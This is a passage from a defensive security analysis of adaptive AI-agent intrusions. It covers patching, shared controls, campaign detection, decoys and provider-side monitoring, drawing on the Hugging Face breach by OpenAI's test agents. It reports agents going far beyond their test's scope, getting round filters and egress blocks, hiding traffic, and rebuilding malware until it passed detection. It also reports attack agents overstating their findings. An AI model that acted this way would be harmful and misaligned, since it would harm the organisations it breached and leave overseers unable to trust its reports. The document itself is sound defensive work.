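For the shared barrier, "nine times in ten" also has to mean that the barrier is sound at nine companies in ten, however often someone tests it. If it failed at random on one attempt in ten, an agent would have a better than even chance of passing it within seven attempts. A correct permission check gives the same result every time, but a filter that estimates whether a request looks malicious may let through the eighth version after rejecting seven. Perplexity's checks on permissions and destinations behaved like a correct permission check, and the agent gained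 nothing by persisting.

### What a fix can leave behind

A patch may repair only part of the problem. The PHP project, for example, had to correct its fix for PHP2Shell in November. Developers under pressure tend to repair the case in the report they received. The underlying mistake may allow other cases, and anyone can see from the published change where to look for them. An agent that compares code before and after a patch could check with almost no extra work whether the fix covers everything.

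Programmers also repeat their mistakes, so when one function has a flaw, similar functions nearby often have related ones. The ExploitGym agents often exploited a flaw near the one they were assigned.

Filters have this problem more often than patches, because a filter's designers have to anticipate every form a request can take. Hugging Face filtered the locations from which its data-processing service could load files. According to *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, an account by the Italian IT company noze, the filter checked remote locations but not local ones. The agent used a local one to read secrets and internal code before it could run any code of its own. The filter presumably worked as its designers intended, but they had considered only remote locations.

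A rejected request can also be useful to an attacker, as a sign that the software behind the filter may still have the flaw.

When something blocked its direct connections out of the network, the agent at Hugging Face sent the traffic through a public application hosted on Hugging Face's own platform. It could do this without a vulnerability advisory because it only needed a service that would forward the traffic.

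### The case for patching

Most of the argument so far favours the critics of patching, but they leave out several things.

Once a machine is patched, an agent can't use that flaw even if it returns a month later with a better model and more ideas, unless somebody reinstalls the old version. Banning an account or network address is a much weaker defense, as the attack on Perplexity showed.

The list of known flaws on a given machine is also finite. Most of the 100,000 new entries in the public catalogue this year concern software that a particular company doesn't run. The median organisation has 16 known-exploited flaws, which a security team can manage even if each one affects hundreds of machines. If a company fixes those 16 quickly, it closes the routes that attackers are most likely to try.

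New flaws keep arriving, as critics point out, but defenders can find them too. OpenAI's agents wrote patches for all 948 of the Linux flaws they found in one run. Whether such work eventually makes attacks rare depends on how many flaws the software contains, and on whether new code adds flaws faster than people remove old ones. Each fix matters if there are few flaws, but if they are nearly endless, an attacker and a defender searching the same program will mostly find different ones, and patching those the defender finds will do little about those the attacker finds.

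Customers of cloud services often don't have to install patches. Markovic notes that cloud providers frequently fix AI-discovered flaws on their own servers without requesting a CVE number. The fix protects every customer at once, and attackers get no advisory to study. Statistics on patching times mostly leave these fixes out, so they probably make patching look somewhat less effective than it is.

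Patching also raises the attacker's costs. If each route has a 5% chance of being open, an attacker needs an average of 20 attempts to break in. If patching halves that chance to 2.5%, the average doubles to 40. At about $2,000 per exploit, roughly what Anthropic's researchers paid for each full Windows exploit, the cost of a break-in rises from $40,000 to $80,000. This assumes the attacker builds each exploit before learning whether the target has the flaw, and uses it only once. An attacker who can check software versions first, or use the same exploit on hundreds of companies, pays much less. When an attempt costs a few cents, as with guessing a file name, having to make twice as many is unlikely to deter attackers.

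Poireault's account of the Moody's report supports the cost argument for now. The analysts think high computing costs and restricted access to the best models limit large autonomous campaigns, but they expect these barriers to be temporary. They cite a UK AI Security Institute estimate that openly available models now lag by four to seven months in cyber ability, down from six to ten.

Failed attempts also leave evidence. David Mytton, chief executive of the security company Arcjet, argues in a commentary for SC Media that most of the roughly 17,600 actions at Hugging Face led nowhere, and that an agent can persist through that many failures where a person can't. Each failure gave defenders a chance to notice the attack.

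In the 20-route example, if the defender notices one failed attempt in ten and ends the whole campaign in response, the attacker's chance of success falls from 64% to about 33%. If better patching also halves the risk on each route, the chance falls to about 19%. Closing a route therefore stops one attempt and gives the defender a chance to stop the rest. The defender loses that chance by only banning the account that failed, because the agent can continue from a new one.

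Patching and blocking are still useful against agents that adapt. Without them, an agent wouldn't need to adapt, because the first known flaw it tried would probably work. But these defences fail if a company relies on them alone and has many routes into its systems, a slow patching process or nobody watching for attacks.

### What the zero-day counts show

Patching can't protect anyone from a flaw before its fix exists, so critics often point to the growing number of zero-days. Otto reports that Google counted 22 exploited zero-days in August 2026, compared with 11 per month earlier in the year and an average of 8 per month in 2025. SiliconANGLE's *Google Threat Intelligence Group warns enterprise systems increasingly targeted by zero-day exploits* (2026) puts the 2025 total at 90, down from a record of 100.

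Markovic gives 11 as Google's average for 2026, from data that run to the end of August, but it is not entirely clear whether that average includes August's 22. If it does, the average for the first seven months was only about 9, which makes August stand out even more.

The jump from an average of 11 zero-days a month to 22 may not reflect a lasting change. If each zero-day were a separate event, a month with 22 or more would occur by chance only about once in 400 months. But attackers often combine several zero-days in one campaign, so a few campaigns could produce a high month. The two PaperCut flaws that attackers used together in late August, for example, probably account for two of the 22. One month is also too short a period to establish a trend.

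The true number for August could be higher than 22, because Google Threat Intelligence Group's count may miss some exploitation. The group warns that its numbers change as investigators discover past incidents, and The Next Web relays a warning that evidence of exploitation often surfaces long after disclosure. Better detection may also explain part of the rise since 2025.

The counts don't show how attackers found the flaws, whether they used AI, or whether a patch had first blocked an older method. A group that turned to a zero-day because a company had patched everything else would look the same in these figures as a group that used one from the start.

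In September, before the August count of 22 appeared, Google attributed the year's growth in exploitation to the fast use of known flaws "rather than a flood of new zero-days", as Greig reported. A rough calculation partly supports this. In 2025, Google counted 127 exploited vulnerabilities, of which 90 were zero-days, leaving 37 others, or about 3 a month. From January to August 2026, it counted 141. Zero-days averaged 11 a month, or 88 in total, leaving 53 others, or nearly 7 a month. The monthly rate therefore roughly doubled for already patched flaws and rose by about half for zero-days, but each contributed about equally to the overall increase. The split is approximate because the totals may come from slightly different lists.

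If the trend is even roughly right, it strengthens the case for both fast patching and defences that don't depend on patches. A company that neglects either one leaves about half of the growth unaddressed.

### Controls that apply to every route

The shared barrier in the calculation stands for defences that limit what attackers can do once inside, whichever flaw or password they used to get in. Companies knew about the main defences of this kind long before AI agents existed.

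Least privilege means giving each account and program only the permissions its work requires. An agent that breaks into a public web server then gains that server's permissions, which should be few. CISA advises giving public-facing systems and automated accounts access only to the internal resources they need. People neglect this because broad permissions are convenient and rarely cause visible trouble until an intrusion.

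Short-lived credentials expire after minutes or hours, so a stolen one soon becomes useless. They would have helped the company where an agent found a working token in old code. They also make an agent's notes less useful, because any credentials recorded there will have expired by the next day. They help less against an agent that uses a credential at once. In the intrusion that Sysdig recorded, the agent needed only 113 seconds for its last two systems, so a credential that expired after an hour would have lasted long enough.

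Segmentation divides a network so that one compromised machine can reach only a few others. Every internal system the agent can contact is another possible route of attack, so segmentation leaves it fewer routes, as does taking servers off the public internet.

Outbound traffic limits restrict where a company's machines can connect. Intruders usually need such connections to receive instructions, fetch tools or send out stolen data. But these limits wouldn't normally stop an agent from looking up vulnerability information, because the model and its search tools usually run on the attacker's computers. The OpenAI case was an exception because the agents ran inside the company's own network.

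A list of forbidden destinations is a poor way to limit outbound traffic. noze reports that the agent at Hugging Face never set up its own server and communicated through ordinary public services, including file-sharing sites and datasets on Hugging Face itself. A list of forbidden destinations is likely to omit such sites because they have good reputations and employees use them every day. A list of permitted destinations is much stricter, but it fails if one permitted service can forward traffic anywhere, as OpenAI's package store could.

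### What was missing at Hugging Face

The Hugging Face intrusion shows how much depends on these controls, mostly because several were missing or incomplete. Based on the technical timeline that Hugging Face published on July 27, noze concludes that the chain "broke on identities, not on code".

On July 11, one stolen credential gave the agent full administrator control over several groups of servers. The credential belonged to a shared connector that had the highest level of access because of a setup error. With least privilege, the stolen credential would have given the agent much less access. The agent also found a key to the company's private network, which let it reach 181 devices. Stricter segmentation would have reduced that number.

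Short-lived credentials failed for a different reason. The agent obtained the secret key that Hugging Face's systems used to sign identity tokens, so it could issue itself new, valid tokens at any time, and expiry dates offered no protection. A signing key needs to be stored where ordinary programs can't read it, even when an attacker controls those programs.

noze describes one lasting change that Hugging Face made afterwards. Cloud machines can usually ask an internal address, called the metadata service, for credentials that let them use other cloud services. At Hugging Face, the programs that processed users' data could reach this address, and the agent used it to obtain credentials. Hugging Face has since blocked access to it from every such program across the cluster.

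This is technically a block, but unlike a filter that recognises one attack, it removes something valuable that any intruder in that position could have used, including one who enters through an undiscovered flaw. Correcting the connector's excessive permissions and protecting the signing key require separate changes.

The limited damage at Hugging Face is weak evidence that its remaining defences worked. An agent gained permission to change the company's source code, but a later review found no unauthorised changes. The agents were looking for information about a test, but a criminal with the same access might have altered the software that Hugging Face distributes or demanded a ransom.

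Mytton suggests reviewing defences by following possible attack paths instead of working through a list of CVE numbers. A company picks an action that would seriously harm it, such as the theft of all its credentials, and works backwards through the barriers that should prevent it. Then it assumes that the first barrier has failed and checks what the attacker could reach. This review could have revealed the connector's permissions, which had no CVE number. The company still needs the CVE list to know which barriers contain published flaws.

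### Protecting the barriers themselves

A barrier that every route must pass is also an attractive target, because breaking it opens every route at once. *M-Trends 2026*, a report from Google's incident response company Mandiant, gives priority in its guidance to backups, identity services and the virtualization layer (the software that runs many virtual servers on one physical machine). Ransomware groups now attack these systematically, because a victim that can't restore its data is under much more pressure to pay.

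Identity services control what each user may do, so an attacker who controls them can defeat least privilege throughout the company. Control of the virtualization layer can similarly let an attacker bypass the separation between servers. Backups limit the harm after a break-in by any route, provided that an intruder with administrator rights can't delete them.

Mandiant also advises strengthening the devices at the edge and centre of a network, because attackers keep exploiting them. Greig reports supporting figures from Google, which show that 14% of the vulnerabilities exploited between January and August affected edge and security appliances, such as firewalls and remote-access systems.

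Firewalls and other barrier devices run software that has flaws, so they need patches too. In the calculation, the shared barrier held nine times in ten, but that rate will soon be much lower at a company that stops patching its firewall because it now relies on barriers. A security team that can patch only a few systems this week should usually start with the ones that protect all the others.

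## Detecting an adaptive campaign from the target's side

Blocking an attack gives the defender time, but that time is wasted if nobody notices the attack. An attacker who changes methods after each failure is harder to notice because most security alerts are designed to detect a single method.

### Why alerts on single techniques miss a campaign

Some detection tools compare activity with a list of known signs of attack, such as the fingerprint of a malicious file. Others learn what normal activity looks like and raise an alert when something differs enough from it. In a report from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, Mittelsteadt, Kraprayoon and colleagues (2026) expect agents to weaken both approaches. An agent that writes new code for each target leaves few known signs, and one that keeps varying its behaviour may never repeat an action often enough to trigger an alert.

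Suppose a company raises an alert when one account fails ten times in an hour at the same kind of action. An agent that tries eight kinds of action and fails six times at each has failed 48 times without triggering an alert. Those failures would clearly look suspicious if someone read them together, but they are spread across the logs of several systems, and the number in each log looks ordinary.

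Rob T. Lee, who co-wrote a post-mortem on the intrusion at Hugging Face, says in a post for the training organisation SANS that each of the agent's probes, on its own, fell below the level at which staff would have followed it up.

Google's Ramsey and Chakravarty (2026) argue in *Detecting and containing AI-powered threats with Google Security Operations agents* that lists of known file fingerprints and network addresses go out of date instantly when attackers can generate new ones for free, so defenders have to detect behaviour. Rules about behaviour have gaps too. When Google used simulated logs to replay a real attack that had spread through the software package Axios, its existing rules caught the middle of the attack but missed the entry point and the final connection back to the attacker. A company with the same gaps would know that one machine had behaved oddly, but might not know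 how the attacker got in or what left the network.

### Linking events into a campaign

Linking means treating separate events as parts of one campaign because they share something, usually an account, infrastructure, timing or an apparent goal.

A shared credential is usually the most reliable way to link sessions to the same attacker. In the intrusion that Sysdig recorded, the attacker's last eight sessions came from six network addresses, so counting sessions per address would have revealed little. Clark notes that all eight used the same stolen key, so a rule that counted sessions per key would have linked them within two minutes.

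Accounts and addresses are less reliable for linking activity to one attacker, because an attacker can keep getting new ones, as the one at Perplexity did. A whole office or mobile network may also share one address, so a careless rule will treat hundreds of strangers as one attacker.

An attacker's infrastructure can help defenders detect a campaign even when no address appears twice. noze reports that the agent at Hugging Face received stolen data through more than a hundred single-use addresses at a public service that records web requests. A list of bad addresses would always have been out of date, but a server that processes datasets has little reason to contact such a service, so a rule based on the type of destination could have caught all of those connections.

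Timing is useful mainly to support other evidence that failures are linked, because unrelated failures constantly happen in the same minute on a large platform. If a new account, a storage service and an internal server all start recording refusals within a few minutes of each other, and the refusals concern the same customer's data, the coincidence is worth investigating.

The apparent goal is often the most durable link between an agent's attempts, and also the hardest to use. Clark argues that an agent can change the order and wording of its commands on every target, but it still has to read credentials, copy a database or gain administrator rights. In the Hugging Face intrusion, according to the security software company Elastic, the agent turned to local files only after a filter had refused its requests for remote addresses. A typical system would record these two techniques under different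 headings, but both were ways to reach the secrets available to one service. A defender who had linked them by goal would have treated the second as much more urgent because of the first.

Defenders still have to infer an agent's goal from what it accessed, and they can get it wrong. An agent that reads a configuration file may be looking for a password, or it may only be trying to identify the system it is on.

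### A million sessions with ten hostile ones

Linking matters so much because attacks are rare compared with ordinary activity. The figures in this example are illustrative and don't come from a real company.

Suppose a service has a million sessions in a week, ten of them hostile. Its detector catches 90% of hostile sessions and wrongly flags 0.1% of innocent ones, which sounds excellent. It produces:

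true alerts = 10 × 0.9 = 9

false alerts = 999,990 × 0.001 = about 1,000

Fewer than one alert in a hundred is real. Ramsey and Chakravarty estimate that a typical manual investigation takes 30 minutes, so one person would need about three months to check a week's alerts.

Suppose the service raises an alert only after it has linked three suspicious failures. If the detector has a 90% chance of catching each one, it catches all three 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 73% of the time, which is about 7 of the 10 hostile sessions. Innocent failures often have a common cause, such as an expired password that makes several programs fail at once. It's therefore safer to allow for one false alert, even though three independent failures would almost never coincide in one session.

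| | Alert on each suspicious failure | Alert on three linked failures |
|---|---|---|
| Hostile sessions flagged | 9 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| Innocent sessions flagged | About 1,000 | 1 |
| Share of alerts that are real | 0.9% | 88% |
| Time to check them at 30 minutes each | 505 hours | 4 hours |

The service now misses three of the ten hostile sessions instead of one. If all ten belong to one campaign, an analyst can probably find the missing three by searching for what the other seven have in common, but if each comes from a separate attacker, the service misses two more attackers. However, with 505 hours of checking to do, the team would probably never have reached some of the nine real alerts in the first column.

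AI can also reduce the checking time. Ramsey and Chakravarty write that Google's triage agent has investigated more than five million alerts and takes about 60 seconds for each. At that speed, the 505 hours of checking would fall to 17. They don't say how often the agent's verdicts are wrong. Only nine of the thousand alerts are real, so an agent that dismissed them all would be right more than 99% of the time. The share of real attacks it dismisses is therefore a more useful measure than its overall accuracy.

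### Signals that defenders have reported

Most of the signals that defenders have seen so far also have innocent explanations.

| Signal | Where defenders saw it | A common innocent cause |
|---|---|---|
| Clusters of varied failures | Hugging Face, Perplexity | An outage or an expired password |
| Rapid changes of method | Hugging Face | An authorised penetration test |
| Bursts of requests | Perplexity | A faulty program that keeps retrying |
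| Rotating accounts or addresses | Perplexity, Sysdig's case | Mobile networks and privacy services |
| Traces of machine-written commands | Sysdig's case, Hugging Face | Employees' own AI agents |
| Repeats of actions that had already worked | Hugging Face | Ordinary automation |

Clusters of failures are probably the most useful of these signals, because an agent has to fail before it adapts. Kaspersky's *Lessons from the Hugging Face breach caused by OpenAI agents* points out that legitimate work rarely causes hundreds of login failures within ten minutes across four different systems. Kaspersky advises companies to learn their normal failure rates and to raise an alert's priority as the rate climbs above normal. A system can also slow or suspend the account responsible while somebody investigates.

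In the Sysdig intrusion, Clark identified an agent from the style of its commands. Hugging Face's responders noticed that the agent they faced repeated actions that had already succeeded, perhaps because several copies were working in parallel or one had lost track of what it had done. It followed skilled moves with malformed or pointless commands. It also left encryption keys behind and mentioned its benchmark in its searches.

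Similar lists appear in Elastic's analysis, the Cloud Security Alliance's *Hugging Face Incident Initial Post-Mortem* (2026), and the notes from a briefing by Evron in *Lessons Learned from the Hugging Face Security Team*. All of them draw on the same team's experience of the same intrusion, so they are not independent confirmation. Some of the signs are also specific to that intrusion, such as searches for the name of a benchmark, which a criminal's agent would have no reason to make.

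A more serious problem is that these traces show only that a model wrote the commands, not that the commands are hostile. Companies now use agents for programming and system administration, and those agents also format their output for a program to read and retry things needlessly. Evron notes that ordinary use of an agent platform resembles an attack, which is probably a particular problem for a company like Hugging Face, whose customers run agents all day. Elastic recommends using these traces as context for other alerts and warns against blocking activity based on them alone.

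Elastic prefers alerts on outcomes, such as a web server program suddenly starting a command shell, a process gathering credentials, or the use of those credentials from an unfamiliar place. It recommends keeping these alerts on even when the program responsible is an approved agent. Elastic also considers a single durable outcome harder to evade than a sequence of events, presumably because an attacker can rearrange a sequence. Weak signals still need to be linked before anybody acts on them, but some events are serious enough to justify an alert on their own. Kaspersky's example is an internal machine's credential turning up in a request from outside, as happened at Hugging Face. By then, however, the attacker has already stolen something.

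### Decoys and planted credentials

A decoy is a fake system, file or credential that legitimate users have no reason to touch, so it should produce almost none of the false alarms in the example above. Defenders have used decoys against human attackers for decades, and several teams have now tested them against agents.

In an early experiment with *Perry* (2025), a framework for experiments with decoys, an agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet stole data in two of ten trials without decoys and in none of ten with each of three decoy strategies. Two successes are too few to prove much. The agent also spent about 90% of its commands on the decoys, which is stronger evidence, though the model is now very old. Around the same time, Ayzenshteyn, Weiss and Mirsky designed traps around specific weaknesses of language models, such as their limited memory (*Cloak, Honey, Trap*).

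*Optional Traps* (Ghifiardi, 2026) provides the clearest test of what decoys add to ordinary security. Ghifiardi built a small data service with a deliberate weakness, a debugging page that gave out a working key to protected records. In the first trial, the service also had decoys elsewhere, but the agent ignored them all, took the real key and obtained the records in six requests.

The main study had 60 sessions with a different model, divided equally among three versions of the service. The agent got the records in all 20 sessions where the debugging page exposed the real key, and in none of the 20 where the page had been removed. In the third version, the page gave out a planted key instead. The agent never got the records, and in 19 of the 20 sessions it used the planted key and the service cut it off.

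So all of the prevention came from removing the weakness, while the decoy added a warning and an automatic response. Comparison with the first trial suggests that a decoy works best where the attacker has to look, such as the place a real secret used to be. The models were very small (4 and 9.7 billion parameters), and in the main study Ghifiardi told the agent which pages to try. A stronger agent might have found another way in or been more suspicious of the key.

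Ghifiardi also found that legitimate agents can trigger decoys, a problem that didn't exist when only people used computers. One agent had the correct key in its instructions but used the planted one instead and lost its access. This happened once, with a small model, but it undermines the assumption that only attackers touch decoys. Ghifiardi recommends responses that are narrow and easy to reverse, such as the 15-minute suspension used in the study.

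*A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents* (Roh, Ryu and colleagues, 2026) describes a defense that uses decoys to move the attacker away from the real system. Before any attack, agents running Claude Opus 4.8 read an application's code and planned fake pages and credentials for it. This took 7 to 16 minutes and cost a little over $2 per application. When a visitor accessed a decoy, or attacked a part of the application that the agents had identified as risky, a router sent all further requests from that visitor to an isolated copy of the application.

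In tests on the 40 web flaws in CVE-Bench, an attacking agent based on Opus 4.8 compromised 26 of the 40 real applications without decoys and 5 with them. ARTEX, an attack framework that criminals have used, went from 20 of 40 to none, although only 31 of the runs with decoys were valid. On 20 new flaws that were not used in designing the defence, ARTEX went from 15 to none. Every attacking agent was told to be sceptical of convenient shortcuts, so these results are stronger evidence than results against a completely trusting agent would be.

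ARTEX's exploit worked on the copy in about half of its runs with decoys. Those exploits would probably have worked on the real application too, so it still needed a patch even though the decoys had protected it. ARTEX also reported a planted secret as genuine in 30 of 120 tasks. In five of those reports, it did so despite correctly labelling another item as a decoy.

The main weakness of the design is how it identifies visitors. In the experiments, the router could always identify the attacker's requests. On a real website it would have to rely on a session or an address, and Roh and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker with a new identity would be treated as a new visitor. An attacker who keeps changing accounts and addresses would often reach the real system again. The decoys would therefore work much better with a way of linking those accounts.

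The largest tests come from Tracebit, which sells decoys for cloud systems. In its earlier benchmark of 951 attack runs, agents took an average of 14 minutes to gain administrator rights. In 95.9% of the runs, decoys gave a warning before the attack succeeded, with a median lead of eight minutes. That lead is useful to a company that responds automatically, but if somebody has to wake up and log in, the attacker would usually finish first.

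Tracebit's *Making attacking agents pay* (2026) tested whether decoys could stop an attack as well as reveal it. Seven models each had two hours and a low-privilege account in a cloud system with real weaknesses. With only simple decoys in place, agents reached at least one objective in 70 of 71 runs. When Tracebit added nine kinds of trap designed to waste an agent's time or mislead it, they did so in 13 of 70.

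One trap was a fake security report that labelled real targets as decoys. Four of the models had reached an objective in 39 of 40 runs, but with the fake report alone they did so in 2 of 40. Some read the report, believed it and stopped. A company that tried this would have to make sure its own staff and agents didn't believe the report too.

The strongest model, OpenAI's Astra, was much harder to fool. It still reached an objective in 8 of 10 runs with all nine traps in place, although its runs averaged 81 minutes instead of 9. Tracebit expects its research to end up in training data and says that more capable models are already harder to deceive. Decoys that mislead an agent may therefore need constant redesign. A planted credential that only triggers an alert should stay effective longer, because an agent sometimes has to try it to find out that it's fake.

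OpenAI has recommended decoys since its own agents' intrusion. Cox (2026), in *Deception and the OpenAI / Hugging Face agentic breach*, quotes OpenAI's Black Hat talk, where it argued that an agent unsure whether a credential is real has to be more careful, and that "uncertainty ultimately slows down an attacker". Cox co-founded Tracebit, and his table of where Tracebit's decoys would have caught the agents is a sales argument written with hindsight. But Lee and the security leaders at Evron's briefing also thought decoys would have helped.

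### How Hugging Face detected the intrusion

Hugging Face already had much of what the critics of single alerts recommend. It collected signals from several systems, and a language model sorted them and looked for connections. Hugging Face says this correlation flagged the compromise.

The warning didn't reach anyone quickly enough because the system "failed to correctly raise the alert's criticality and trigger the on-call team", according to Hugging Face's technical timeline, as quoted by Cox. noze concludes that the system didn't correlate the signals while the attack was running. Hugging Face's own disclosure contradicts this, as do Kaspersky's analysis and Evron's notes, which describe alerts firing at the wrong level. The best-supported account is that the system correlated the signals but rated the alert too low.

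If a system rates a group of events by the most serious event in it, it will rate a hundred minor failures as minor, however clearly they belong together. The rating also has to account for the number and variety of events and whether they seem to share a goal.

Kaspersky notes that for several days earlier, Hugging Face's defences had blocked the agent's attempts to make the company's servers fetch forbidden addresses, and nobody reacted. When an agent learns from failures, a run of blocked attempts is a warning that other attempts are coming. Monitoring systems often log blocked attempts as information only, on the reasonable view that the defence worked, so this warning can be missed.

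The weekend timing probably made things worse. By noze's count, the agent performed 7,677 of its roughly 17,600 actions on Saturday, July 11. Hugging Face has since changed its alerting so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes "any day of the week".

### Reconstructing 17,600 actions

After Hugging Face stopped the intrusion, it had to find out what the agent had done. According to *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, this was difficult because the few actions that mattered were hidden among thousands of failed ones.

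While stopping the attack, Hugging Face's staff retrieved some of the agent's logs from a test application outside the company's network, which the agent had used as its base. These logs were the most important source of evidence. Staff matched the commands in them with records from Hugging Face's own servers and grouped the actions into about 6,280 clusters.

Much of the agent's traffic was compressed, split up and scrambled. The staff first tried hosted models, which refused to help, and then decoded most of the traffic with GLM-5.2, an open model running on their own machines. According to noze, a plain search of the logs found only a quarter of the secrets that the agent had exposed, and decoding the traffic with the agent's own key revealed the rest. A company relying on the plain search would have left the rest in use, and the attacker could have used any of them to get back in.

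Hugging Face says AI analysis took hours instead of the usual days. The results still had to be treated with care because the logs contained things the agent had made up. Lee writes that fragments of benchmark code looked just like rootkits, programs that hide an intruder's presence. The team couldn't tell the two apart, so it rebuilt about a third of its infrastructure from clean copies. This was expensive, but safer than trusting a reconstruction of which machines the agent had really changed.

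Hugging Face and Perplexity owe much of their detailed knowledge to the attacker's own records, which few victims will be able to obtain. A company with only its own logs would see the requests that reached its systems, but little of the planning that connected them. The 17,600 actions are only those Hugging Face could recover, so the real total is probably higher.

### What if agents become quieter?

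Many of these signals exist because current attack frameworks give up stealth for speed, as Google's analysts found. A slower or more careful agent might produce fewer failures and no bursts, so defenders may be learning to catch only the clumsy ones.

The evidence so far partly supports this objection. Perplexity didn't flag the quiet exploration that came before the fast sweeps. At Hugging Face, the low-volume reconnaissance on July 10, which totaled 1,135 actions, doesn't seem to have prompted a response. The published cases also exclude campaigns that nobody detected, so the attacks in progress now may be quieter on average than the ones defenders have described.

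Being quiet slows the attacker down, though, so it helps most when the attacker is in no hurry. In the earlier 20-route example, the attacker had a 33% chance of success if the defender noticed one failure in ten and ended the campaign. If the agent is more careful and the defender notices only one failure in fifty, the chance rises to 55%, close to the 64% it would be if nobody were watching. But if the careful agent has time for only 10 of the 20 routes, its chance falls to 37%, only slightly better than the noisy agent's.

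If better linking lets the defender notice three failures in ten, the attacker's chance of success falls to 15%. Mittelsteadt and colleagues also conclude that even modest improvements in detection can sharply reduce this chance.

Some defences hardly depend on the volume of attack traffic. A planted credential triggers an alert the first time anyone uses it, however slowly the attacker works. An alert on an outcome, such as a web server's credential appearing in a request from outside, also needs only one event. A slow attack also gives the company more time to install patches and lets short-lived credentials expire.

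Events are harder to link when they are far apart. A company that deletes its logs after 30 days can't connect a failure in March with one in June, so it should keep at least a summary of refused attempts for much longer. No single company can see a campaign that makes one or two attempts at each of several hundred organisations. Mittelsteadt and colleagues want companies to share alerts in a common format for this reason, and Perplexity's warnings to the two other targets show that even informal sharing can help.

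### What a security team could measure

The number of blocked attacks is a poor measure of how well a company handles an adaptive campaign, because a persistent agent can keep raising that number by trying again.

| Measure | What it reveals |
|---|---|
| Time from the first linked failure to containment | How long the attacker had to keep trying |
| Time from an urgent alert to the first response, by day and hour | Whether alerts reach anyone at night and at weekends |
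| Share of the steps in a drill that end up in one case | Whether linking works |
| Share of alerts that are real, and hours spent on the rest | Whether the team can keep up |
| Decoy alerts caused by the company's own staff and agents | How far to trust a decoy alert |
| Attempts that continue after containment under other accounts | Whether the response ended the campaign or only closed one account |

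The clock for the first measure should start at the earliest failure that investigators later connect to the campaign, even if nobody noticed it at the time. At Perplexity, starting the clock at the alert would have left out the nine days before it.

Teams can compare their containment time with how fast attackers move. Kaspersky says the agent at Hugging Face gained administrator privileges within 13 hours, and agents in Tracebit's cloud tests took an average of 14 minutes. A team that needs a day to contain an intrusion would have been too late in both cases. Few teams can contain one by hand within 14 minutes, so at least the first step has to be automatic. In one of Ghifiardi's tests, the system refused the attacker's otherwise valid credential about 0.3 seconds after a login to a decoy, while another client completed all 100 of its requests.

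Most companies have too few real intrusions to calculate a meaningful average, so they will have to get these numbers from drills. Kaspersky recommends testing how quickly key staff respond at night and at weekends. Some drills should also use a tester who makes only a few attempts a day, because a fast, noisy tool will make a company's defenses look better than they are.

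## Monitoring by the companies that supply the models

The supplier of a hosted model, which runs on the supplier's own computers, can see much that a target can't. An agent that uses such a model leaves traces of all its attempts with the supplier, perhaps under a single account, even if it spreads them over hundreds of organisations.

| | What the target sees | What the model provider sees |
|---|---|---|
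| Goal | Only what the agent tried to reach | Often the operator's own instructions |
| Lookups | Almost nothing | The advisories, code and research that the model reads |
| Failures | Requests that its own systems refused | Failures at every target, and how the model explained them |
| Next step | Nothing until it arrives | Often the plan |
| Outcome | What happened on its systems | What the agent reported |

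A user's account can show the model supplier activity that the user's targets would not see. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026) describes Russian operators who used ChatGPT mainly to write reports for an unknown superior about their propaganda work in Latin America. The news outlets they were trying to fool would not have seen those reports.

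Providers are worse placed to judge whether an attack worked. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the attackers' agents often overstated their findings and sometimes reported credentials that didn't work. A provider that believed all the agents' claims would count break-ins that never happened.

### From a flagged request to a warning

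Monitoring usually starts with classifiers, programs that check requests for signs of misuse. A classifier can stop a request immediately or flag the account for a person to review. Anthropic's investigators also get leads from partners and public sources, according to the company's *Threat Intelligence* page. The investigators work out what the account was doing and, where they can, who was behind it. They close the account, use what they learned to improve the classifiers, and sometimes inform governments, other companies or the public.

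The 2025 espionage case shows these steps in practice. In mid-September, Anthropic detected a group using its programming agent, Claude Code, against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic believes the Chinese state sponsors the group. Claude did an estimated 80% to 90% of the hands-on work. In one example, it spent one to four hours finding a flaw and building an exploit, and a person then spent two to ten minutes reviewing and approving the next step.

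The attackers' software split the work into small tasks that each looked legitimate, and the operators said they were doing authorised security testing. According to Anthropic, the sustained activity eventually triggered detection. Providers therefore have to link events, as targets do, but they can link them across many victims.

Anthropic investigated for ten days. It closed accounts as it found them, notified affected organisations where it thought this appropriate, and worked with the authorities. It confirmed a handful of successful intrusions. The report doesn't give the campaign's start date, so it's hard to judge how much harm the monitoring prevented.

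Ten days is too long to stop a single fast intrusion. Anthropic's September threat report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), describes criminals who went from one stolen developer token to full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours. Only an automatic block could have interrupted that attack. Human review is more useful for protecting the next targets and for warning victims who haven't noticed an intrusion.

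Such warnings can come late. On July 20, 2026, OpenAI asked Hugging Face to help cancel some Hugging Face credentials it had found while investigating its own agents. Willison notes that Hugging Face had already cancelled them. OpenAI says the safeguards in its public products would have identified the agents' behaviour as unsafe, but it had disabled some safeguards for the tests. OpenAI made this judgement about its own product after the event. If it's right, OpenAI was best placed to notice the attack but missed it because it wasn't applying its normal monitoring to its own work.

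### What the threat reports record

A model provider could search its records for an agent that fails against a defence, looks up public vulnerability information and then changes its method. The published cases contain parts of this sequence but not all of it.

In the 2025 campaign, Claude researched exploitation techniques after finding a flaw, but Anthropic doesn't describe a defender blocking it first. The 2026 report has a better example of adaptation, by a Russian espionage group that Anthropic calls GTG-20006. The group's AI agents checked whether security products detected its malicious software. When one did, they modified and rebuilt the software until it was no longer detected. This is clearly a response to a block, but of the simplest kind, a variation on the same tool. Anthropic doesn't mention the agents looking up advisories or research.

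Anthropic concludes that attackers can now, at least in theory, get past new detections faster than defenders can write them. The case supports this for defences that recognise a particular file. But Anthropic gives no figures for how long it took to rebuild a file or how often a rebuilt file worked against a real victim. Rebuilding a file also doesn't help an attacker whose stolen account lacks the necessary permissions.

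Two other groups in the report did use public vulnerability information. Agents working for GTG-10007, a Chinese-speaking group, looked up earlier proofs of concept while searching security products for new flaws. One of the group's workflows produced more than a dozen possible zero-days in a month. Criminals linked to the ShinyHunters extortion group appear to have collected bug bounty submissions (reports of flaws that companies pay researchers to find) to learn about particular targets. Anthropic doesn't say that either group looked for this information because it had been blocked.

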